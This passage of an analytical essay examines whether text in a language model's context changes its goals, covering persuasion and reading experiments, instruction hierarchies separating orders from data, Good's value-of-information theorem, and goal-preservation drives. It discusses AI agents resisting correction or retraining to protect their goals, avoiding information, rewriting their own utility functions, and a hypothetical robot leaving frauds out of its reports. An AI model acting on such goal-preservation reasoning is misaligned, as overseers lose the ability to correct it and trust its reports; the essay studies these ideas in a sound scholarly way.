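Geng and colleagues found larger shifts when one model tried to persuade another. The models debated moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, and the researchers picked cases on which the two disagreed. After ten rounds, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 per cent. GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent when the persuader was told to rely on facts, data and research, compared with 65.7 per cent for appeals to empathy and 60.8 per cent for appeals to its values. Claude Sonnet 4 responded slightly more to empathy than to facts. Because the debate and reading experiments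 covered different topics, their results can't show how much of the gap between them comes from the persuasion itself.

Longer exposure did not always produce a larger shift. The researchers had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of selected texts. The share of changed answers generally grew with length when the texts were conservative, but with progressive texts, answers usually changed early or not at all. In the persuasion experiments, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

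The researchers also checked whether the shift came from the passages that dealt with each policy. They ranked a text's sentences by similarity in meaning to the policy question and blanked out the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200. On three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after the full texts and 83 to 90 per cent after the censored ones. From this and other results, they concluded that the broad framing of a text contributes more to the shift than its specific information about the topic.

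The reverse test complicates this conclusion. When Grok 4 read only the ten closest sentences from the conservative texts, it changed 77 per cent of its answers, and with 200 sentences it changed 90 per cent. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book without them was therefore enough to produce most of the shift. One would expect this if the model infers a general outlook from whatever it reads, because ten sentences of political argument can reveal an author's politics about as well as a thousand.

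### How much of the shift is chance

A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Geng and colleagues did not run the natural control, which is to ask the question twice with nothing in between and count the changes. They tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, and random changes alone would put it above zero. Even in that test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from just below zero to about 11 per cent.

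The research condition is a rough substitute for a measure of random variation. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its stated answers after researching the same books, so it probably changes few of them at random, and reading seems to account for most of the shift in its answers. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their actions almost as often after a little research as after reading a whole book, so much of the change in their actions may be random.

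Grok 4 is an exception. After reading four of the conservative books, it changed between 59 and 70 per cent of its actions, compared with 10 to 27 per cent after researching those books. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But these figures come from the appendix, where Grok 4's average over all 14 texts is 32.5 per cent, not the 23.3 per cent given in the main results. The figures for GPT-5's stated beliefs also differ, though by less (10.4 per cent instead of 13.5). The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

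The actions are also hard to interpret. In one task, the model processes entry applications at a border and denies one from a traveller with missing documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. An agent with no view on immigration might also deny the application because it thinks a border officer has to follow the rules.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gives a better measure of random variation, because it compares runs with identical prompts on the same day and runs on different days. Changing the order of the questions added to the random variation, but most models remained recognisable. After 25 days, the judgments of Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus on presidential actions had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points, while on a single day they differed from those of other models by 0.67 to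 0.88 points.

Other work suggests that a model's political positions can stay much the same despite a good deal of context. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models went through four stages of role-play, and their scores moved by an average of 0.61 points on a 200-point conservative-to-liberal scale, with no model moving more than 8.5 points. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the prompting method and found no change of stance in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, and a change in the other 98. Neither result contradicts the reading experiment, because role-play scenarios and reworded questions don't supply 80,000 words with a single political outlook.

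### Newer models and plainer text

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, ran a cleaner test on newer models, sampling each prompt repeatedly and including a baseline with no added text. They wrote 24 everyday decisions for an organisation, each between a cautious option, such as checking once more, and a less cautious one. Before the decision, the model read a short account of things going well or badly (defects, delays, shortages), without being asked to use it.

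Without any account, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50 per cent of the time. This fell to 0.5 per cent after an account of failures and rose to 67 per cent after an account of successes. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share fell from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent after failures and rose to 83 per cent after successes. On average across the decisions, all eight models preferred the cautious option after an account of failures and the less cautious option after an account of successes.

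In a further experiment, five smaller models read real opinions from Reddit about housing, energy and working arrangements. Replacing one opinion with its opposite changed the probability of a choice by 28 to 56 percentage points, depending on the topic. The researchers also used neutral text as a control, but it sometimes changed the models' choices too. Neutral passages about work raised the preference for remote working by about 8 points.

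*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a much smaller effect from a different kind of context, a model's own earlier verdicts. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. Temkit repeated every judgment ten times, and about 96 per cent of the answers in fresh conversations agreed with the majority. Earlier verdicts moved later ones by about 5 percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about answers that the software could not classify.

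The work of Zheng and colleagues is the better guide to what information does, because a series of verdicts is closer to a demonstration than to a report. Their accounts of failures are plain reports of events, and models reacted to them more strongly than to most of the political books.

### A belief, a preference or a role

A model that becomes more cautious after reading about failures may have changed only a belief. Defects in one delivery are some reason to expect defects in the next, so an agent that already wants to avoid losses should check more carefully. Zheng and colleagues doubt that the accounts the model read justified so large a change. They found that the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, described the account as limited evidence but still used it to justify the model's choice. The model seems to have kept an old preference and changed its belief too much, which would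 be a fault in how it weighs evidence rather than a change of goal.

The political shifts are harder to explain as changes of belief. A book might convince a model that sudden reforms usually fail, and this general claim would support conservative answers on many subjects, even without the passages about each policy. But such a factual claim seems too weak to reverse most of Grok 4's answers on the ten questions.

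The model may have come to value order or tradition for its own sake, but the results do not require this explanation, and answers to a questionnaire would be poor evidence for it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with left-wing parties. But when leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, most agreed more with centrist parties. Across the eight models he compared on both tests, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. If a stated opinion does not govern a model's choices, it is probably not one of the model's fundamental preferences, so a change in that opinion need not mean those preferences have changed.

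The remaining possibility is that the model took on a role. A question about which statement "you" agree with does not specify who is answering, and a model that has just summarised a conservative classic may continue as the kind of writer who would agree with it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) similarly notes that when a political question has a built-in premise, a changed answer may reflect engagement with the premise as well as a changed position. The role explanation seems the most likely for Grok 4, because its answers changed on many subjects at once and followed the book's general outlook. To strengthen this explanation, someone could ask the model, with the book still in its context, to carry out a task with a clearly stated goal unrelated to politics.

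Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shopping. Five models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and there was always one correct choice. The models also read reviews of features that were not on the list, such as the packaging. These reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. The effect was larger when the wrong product failed a requirement (13.5 points) than when it only cost more (8.1 points).

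The shopping models probably failed to pursue the goal they had, in the way a distracted person picks up the wrong box. A change of role does not explain the result well, since the role and the goal were explicit and the reviews suggested no others. Nor does a changed belief about quality, since criticism of the wrong product raised its probability by 17 points, almost as much as the 19 points from praise. Being mentioned mattered far more than being recommended. Dietrich and List's cake eater also responded to whatever had become salient, but in that case it was health, which the eater could care about.

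The context therefore seems to affect the model in several ways at once, but only a change of role changes what the model is trying to do. Whether this is a change in a fundamental preference depends on what counts as the agent. The weights contain a lasting disposition to act out whatever role the context suggests, and reading does not alter it. But the clerk who wants low fares has no reason to become the assistant who wants low emissions, so the annual report caused that change without giving the clerk a reason for it. The report served as evidence only if the model had a standing aim behind both roles, such as doing what the company wants, and used the report to work out what the company wanted.

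### When the context is cleared

If the travel agent starts a new conversation, the annual report no longer affects it and the old behaviour returns. This does not show that the goal never changed, because clearing the context also deletes the company's instruction and the employee's request. The model loses both its original goal and the changed one, then gets a new goal from whatever text comes next.

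People's priorities can also change briefly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 American adults, some of whom discussed a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their priorities shifted more towards personal concerns than the others' did, but the shift had faded by the next task. Most people would hesitate to say that these participants' fundamental values had changed. They would be more willing to say so of someone whose priorities never shifted back, even though that person's state of mind during the task might have been the same.

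Duration is a reasonable test for people because they go on living after the task, but a language-model agent may do everything it ever does toward a goal within one conversation. If the travel agent buys a train ticket because of the annual report, clearing its context does not cancel the ticket. The running agent's goal therefore seems to have changed, even though the model stored in the weights did not.

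Persistent memory makes this distinction less useful. Many assistants can now save notes and load them into later conversations. Suppose the travel agent reads the annual report and saves the note "Prefer trains to planes for this client." The preference will return in every later conversation, even though the weights haven't changed. In practice, the agent has acquired a lasting goal by reading.

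The note also leaves out the reason. In the first conversation, the preference for trains rested on a fact about the organisation, and a correction to the annual report could have reversed it. A month later, the agent has only the note, which looks like an instruction. If it learns that the organisation has resumed flying, nothing in the note shows that this news is relevant. The derived preference now works like a fundamental one because the agent saved the conclusion without the premises. Saving "The annual report shows staff took half as many flights, so the client may prefer trains" would keep the connection between the preference and the fact behind it.

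Geng and colleagues measured shifts only immediately after the reading, and leave for later work the question of whether they last. Agents may also drift gradually over long tasks, although *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found little drift in simulated characters. Those played by GPT-4o changed their values in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The simplest remedy for the effect that Temkit measured is to start a fresh context for each item, but an agent that relies on its memory would lose what makes it useful.

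### Keeping orders and reports apart

Developers try to control which text can set a model's task by ranking the sources. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec describes a "chain of command" in which the company that makes the model sets rules that nobody else can override. Businesses that build products on the model can add instructions within those rules, and users' instructions have the lowest priority. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that a model should follow lower-priority text, including earlier dialogue and tool output, only where it does not conflict with higher-priority instructions. It also reports that models can internally give too much weight to a user's request, which then overrides the instruction that should have limited it.

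Researchers have begun to test longer rankings of instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a numbered privilege to each instruction and requires the model to obey the instruction with the lower number when two conflict. The thirteen models tested include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ranking instructions by priority from deciding whether a piece of text is an instruction at all. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the ability to separate instructions from data, for models that answer a single message, and gives a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. A model should carry out a sentence such as "translate this into French" when it is given as an instruction, but treat the same sentence as material to work on when it appears inside a document. Developers have tried to teach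 this by giving the network an extra signal that marks which segment each word belongs to, and by training it to ignore instructions embedded in data.

Even a perfect ranking of instructions would not stop information from changing what a model does. The accounts of failures and the product reviews contained no instructions, so a ranking had nothing to overrule. Zheng and colleagues moved their accounts from the user's message to the labelled output of a tool. In four of five models, the accounts still shifted decisions in the same directions as before, while the fifth, Mistral, became less cautious after bad news. The label identified the source of the text, but knowing the source does not determine how much weight the text should get.

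Warnings to the model had a limited effect too. A reminder to evaluate the material critically reduced the effect of bad news by about 37 per cent but slightly increased the effect of good news. A reminder to be objective narrowed the gap between opposing Reddit opinions by 15 to 20 per cent. Longer reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, the only model tested with its reasoning mode both on and off. It responded about 24 points more strongly to good news with the mode on.

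A language model could imitate an agent with a fixed utility function if its instructions specified exactly what to maximise, but people describe tasks in ordinary words, and the model needs facts to interpret them. For example, "Book trips for our staff" does not specify whether to prioritise cost or emissions. The company might want the model to consider its annual report when deciding, and a model that ignored the report would then serve the company worse. Developers therefore can't simply stop documents from influencing how a model interprets its task. They would have to teach it to distinguish documents that show what the company wants from those that only make some other character easier to imagine.

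## Whether an agent would have reason to refuse the information

An agent that knew a document might change its goal could decide not to open it. Decision theory gives a strong general argument against ever refusing information, but it assumes that the information will not change the agent's goal.

### Why free evidence does no harm

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before deciding. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

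Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof. Write h for a hypothesis about the world, p for a report the agent might receive, and U(a, h) for the utility of taking action a if h is true. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action to cover every report it might have read. The best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σₚ Σₕ P(h and p) U(a, h) ].

An agent that reads first can pick a different action for each report, and expects

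Σₚ max over a of [ Σₕ P(h and p) U(a, h) ].

The second number can't be smaller than the first, because the agent could respond to every report with the action it would have chosen without the report. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax for each state will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must set the same tax for all of them.

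The mining program does better on average by waiting for the survey. Without it, the program drills at mine A, which is worth 70. There is a 28 per cent chance that the survey finds no sign of ore, in which case the program drills at B for an expected 40. Otherwise, the chance of ore at A rises to about 93 per cent, and drilling there is worth about 93.3. The average with the survey is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 93.3, or 78.4, a gain of 8.4. If no result could have changed where the program drilled, it would have neither gained nor lost by waiting.

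Good's proof assumes that the agent can get the evidence without spending money or time or missing other opportunities, that looking does not affect what the action's success depends on, and that the agent updates by conditioning and then takes the best action. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that use Jeffrey conditioning on uncertain evidence. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false", and Ahmed and Salow describe two kinds of counterexample.

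In one example, a clock has a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance leaves three neighbouring positions open. The true one is in the middle, but the viewer can't tell. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54, and becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. Suppose a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Someone who looks will always buy the losing bet, while someone who doesn't look will sensibly buy neither. Ahmed and Salow accept that their account of what a viewer learns from a glance is open to dispute. If they are right, an agent can have a reason to avoid information even when its goal is not in danger.

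According to Wheeler, the traditional answer to such cases is that every apparent exception involves a hidden disadvantage of learning. A change of goal could be one such disadvantage. Good's proof leaves it out because the same U(a, h) appears in both formulas, so the agent makes its later choice with its current utility function.

### When reading might cost the agent its goal

Suppose a program manages a forest for timber and has to decide which trees to fell next year. If it decides now, the plan will be worth 5 according to its present goal. It could first read a long ecological report, which would help it to choose better trees and raise the value of the plan to 8. But the report might also turn the program into a conservationist that fells nothing, and by its present goal that is worth 0. If q is the chance of losing the goal, reading is worth

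(1 − q) × 8 + q × 0 = 8 − 8q.

Reading the report is worth more than 5, the value of deciding without it, only if q, the program's chance of losing its goal, is below 0.375. If q is 20 per cent, reading is worth 6.4, so the program should read the report. If q is 50 per cent, reading is worth 4, and the program should decide without it.

The threshold depends on what the program would do after the change. If the new goal still led it to fell a few trees, for a value of 4, reading would be worthwhile as long as q was below 0.75. If the new goal led it to sabotage other timber companies that it now wants to succeed, for a value of −8, the threshold would fall to 0.1875. An agent therefore has much more reason to refuse information that would make it work against its present goal than information that would only distract it.

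Reading a report cannot change the goal of an agent with a fixed utility function, so q is zero, reading is worth 8, and Good's theorem applies in full. The agent might still refuse a report for reasons unrelated to preserving its goal. Bostrom lists several in the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, including the effort and resources needed to acquire knowledge, a final goal of remaining ignorant of something, and strategic situations in which other agents can see what the agent knows.

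Refusing is also rarely the only way to protect a goal. The forest program could settle its felling plan before reading the report, but then the report could not improve the plan. Or it could ask a separate program to read the report and pass on only the tree measurements. If those measurements provided all of the improvement to the plan and carried no risk, this option would be worth 8.

### Goals that protect themselves

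The forest program's reason for caution is an example of a more general argument. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all goal-seeking systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification. He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. If someone tried to make it value draughts as well, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

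Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them. He restricts the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. He thinks that for software agents, keeping final goals may be a more basic aim than survival. A program that can make exact copies of itself has little need to preserve any one copy, but it needs the copies to keep pursuing its goal.

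Omohundro and Bostrom both think that an agent's reason to keep its goals can be outweighed. Omohundro suggests that a system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would prefer partly changed goals to destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or discard a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth. In these cases the agent accepts the change because it judges that doing so serves its old goal better than refusing would.

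Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take those means, it no longer has the goal. In a LessWrong discussion, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies with a version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

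The disagreement seems to be about what having a goal involves. A utility function assigns a low number to an unpainted wall whether or not the agent will still care about it, so an agent that maximises that function has a reason to press the button. An agent that cared about a blue wall only while it wanted one would have no such reason. One of the paper's authors says in the discussion that AI systems might plausibly preserve their goals for other reasons, and that the paper argues against the claim that instrumental rationality alone would make them do so.

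### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the utility function (or, in another version, the policy) that it will have at the next step. It values an action by adding the utility of the immediate result to a discounted value for everything that follows:

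Q(a) = E[ u + γV ].

Here E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The formula does not specify whether u is the agent's present utility function or its next one, or whether V is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing as it does now. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how each defines u and V.

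| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to follow | Attitude to modifying itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | favours it | cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids it | resists correction |

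In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 to everything. A hedonistic agent has reason to type the command. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, it expects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, the highest possible, without having to win another game. A realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is bad according to its current utility function, so it does not type the command. An ignorant agent gives the same value to every modification because it does not see that any of them will affect its later choices.

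*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) described an agent that would not modify its utility function, but assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that assumption and proved that every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties, will make only modifications that leave its later actions optimal by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

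"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers made a mistake in that goal, the realistic agent will protect the mistake too. The proof also assumes the agent knows how each action will modify it, and covers only changes the agent makes to itself. A document that changes its reader is closer to a case in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where the environment can read and write the agent's program.

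The three kinds of agent can still be compared on the forest program's choice if reading the report is treated as an action with a known chance q of installing a new utility function. A realistic program values reading at 8 − 8q, as before. An ignorant one values it at 8 whatever q is, and would undergo the change without noticing. If the new goal would rate an untouched forest at 10 on the same scale, a hedonistic program values reading at 8 × (1 − q) + 10q, or 8 + 2q, so the value it places on reading rises with the risk to its present goal. When q is 0.5, the realistic, ignorant and hedonistic programs value reading at 4, 8 and 9 respectively, and only the realistic one refuses.

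### Motive, foresight and opportunity

An agent needs three things to refuse information in order to protect its goal: a motive, a way to foresee that the information would change the goal, and the ability to act on that forecast. The designs discussed so far differ on all three.

It is unclear whether an agent whose goal refers to objects in its model of the world would have reason to refuse information that changes the model. The diamond agent can't work out beforehand how bad it would be to discover nuclear physics. It might learn from the history of science that theories get replaced, but it couldn't describe the new theory without already having it. To avoid the discovery, it would have to stop investigating why its predictions fail, and that would make it worse at producing diamonds. It seems to have more reason to prepare a good method of translating its goal into the terms of a new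 theory, which Bostrom mentions as one reason to change how a goal is represented.

Whether a value learner has reason to refuse information depends on which goal it uses to judge the future. Suppose the hospital robot, with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, can choose whether to talk to the nurse. The chance that she will mention the robot that bumped into patients is 80 per cent if safety is the right function and 20 per cent if speed is. If the robot does talk to her, it will hear the remark with probability 0.44 and then take the careful trip. Otherwise it will go fast.

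If the robot's goal is to serve whichever function is right, talking to the nurse is worth 7.84 on average, compared with 6.0 for going fast without asking, as Good's theorem implies. But suppose the designers built the robot as a series of agents, each of which takes its current weights as its final goal. By those weights, the careful trip that follows the nurse's remark is worth only 5.6. Talking to her is then worth 0.44 × 5.6 + 0.56 × 6.0, or about 5.82, which is less than 6.0, so the robot will avoid her.

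Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Armstrong adds that the problem is worse for an agent that learns while acting, because its current values can then repeatedly interfere with the choice of the next ones. A robot whose goal is to serve the right function, whatever that is, avoids this problem, but it can still have a reason to avoid particular questions if its learning process is riggable.

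A trained neural network may have a motive to refuse information if it has a goal that its other abilities could serve, but it would find it very hard to foresee how the information would change its goals. Nobody could have told from reading a set of ordinary instructions that training on them would weaken a model's compassion for animals. The network usually can't refuse anyway, because its developers choose the training text. The warehouse robot is an exception because it trains each night on its own reports. If it wanted to protect its generosity to customers, it could leave the refund frauds out of those reports.

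A language model that takes its goal from its context can sometimes act on a forecast of how information would change that goal. An agent that searches the web, for example, decides which pages to open, but it can't decline a message that has already arrived. Suppose the travel agent is acting as the clerk who wants low fares, and has learned that long documents can lead models to adopt other roles. It could then have a reason to leave the organisation's annual report unopened, or to use a separate conversation to extract the office address. This assumes that the model judges its possible future roles by the standard of its present one, as a realistic agent would. A model that only continues the text it is given need not make this comparison.

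### Agents that would welcome the change

An agent might also think that a goal formed after reading the report would be better than its present one. Bostrom allows that an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. He uses the same idea to explain why some people decide to have children. They may not value the child for its own sake now but expect to later, and they may already want to become someone who does.

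If the forest program had such a goal, becoming a conservationist would no longer be worth 0 judged by its current goals. Suppose it thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a conservationist goal reached through the report would be an improvement, and valued that outcome at 10 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The change would then be worth 6 on average, which is more than the 5 it gets by deciding now, so it should read the report however large q is.

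This reasoning resembles the hedonistic agent's in that both agents look forward to having a new goal, but an agent that trusts better-informed judgement has to care how that goal came about. The hedonistic chess player would accept any goal that gave it high scores, including one installed by a bug. An agent that trusts better-informed judgement has a reason to welcome a change caused by evidence about what it already cares about, but that reason does not apply to a change like the bereaved partygoer's loss of taste for company. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart beforehand. Afterwards, the agent will judge the change by its new goal, and may be just as satisfied with a bad change as with an improvement.

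L. A. Paul's work suggests that people can't know what a transformative experience will be worth to them until they have had it. If the same is true of the forest program, it can't supply the numbers its decision requires. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible rules for how such agents decide. If the program could only narrow q to between 0.2 and 0.6, reading would be worth anything from 3.2 to 6.4, and the comparison with 5 would have no definite answer.

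A machine may be able to avoid part of this difficulty in a way that people can't. The program's owner could give the report to 100 simulated copies of the program and count how many stop managing the forest for timber. If 30 did, the original could estimate q at 0.3 and decide to read. A realistic program can learn all it needs from the copies, because it needs to know what its later self would do but not what it would be like to have the new goal. Paul's problem is more serious for the program that wants to defer to its later judgement, because it can learn from the copies which goal they adopted but not whether that goal is better.

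### Whether AI systems avoid information in practice

A limited search found no experiments in which AI systems avoid information to protect their preferences, though some may exist. The nearest match, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), tested whether models look for evidence that a product is unsafe before deploying it. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When a named safety report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 68 per cent and o3 in 48 per cent.

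Tafveez tested whether models avoid evidence because knowing about a problem would oblige them to fix it, as people sometimes do. In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when looking was free and carried no obligation. Deducting 60 points for looking reduced the rate to between 18 and 72 per cent. When looking was free but finding a problem would oblige the model to fix it and might delay or cancel the project, o3 looked only 40 per cent of the time. When Tafveez kept the obligation but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Opus always looked in both conditions.

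The models therefore seem to have avoided costs and threats to their score more than knowledge itself. None of their explanations for skipping the evidence counted as strategic ignorance. This is weak evidence about their motives, because Tafveez also found that the models' explanations often omitted what had changed their decisions. The evidence they could skip also concerned a product and posed no danger to the models' own goals.

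One result suggests that such models might not weigh a risk to their goals sensibly. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent changed the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points, although the models usually explained their choices in terms of expected value. A model that responded as weakly to the chance of losing its goal might wrongly open the ecological report or wrongly refuse it.

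Resisting retraining is different from avoiding information. The models that refused to have their preferences replaced in Hao and Ho's scenarios were objecting to a direct edit, and they were not offered any facts to refuse. An agent could resist every edit to its weights and still read whatever it came across, particularly if it did not realise that reading could change its goal. To test for avoidance, researchers could offer a model a document that would help with its task, tell it how many copies of the model had dropped the task after reading the document, and vary that number while ensuring that reading had no other drawback.
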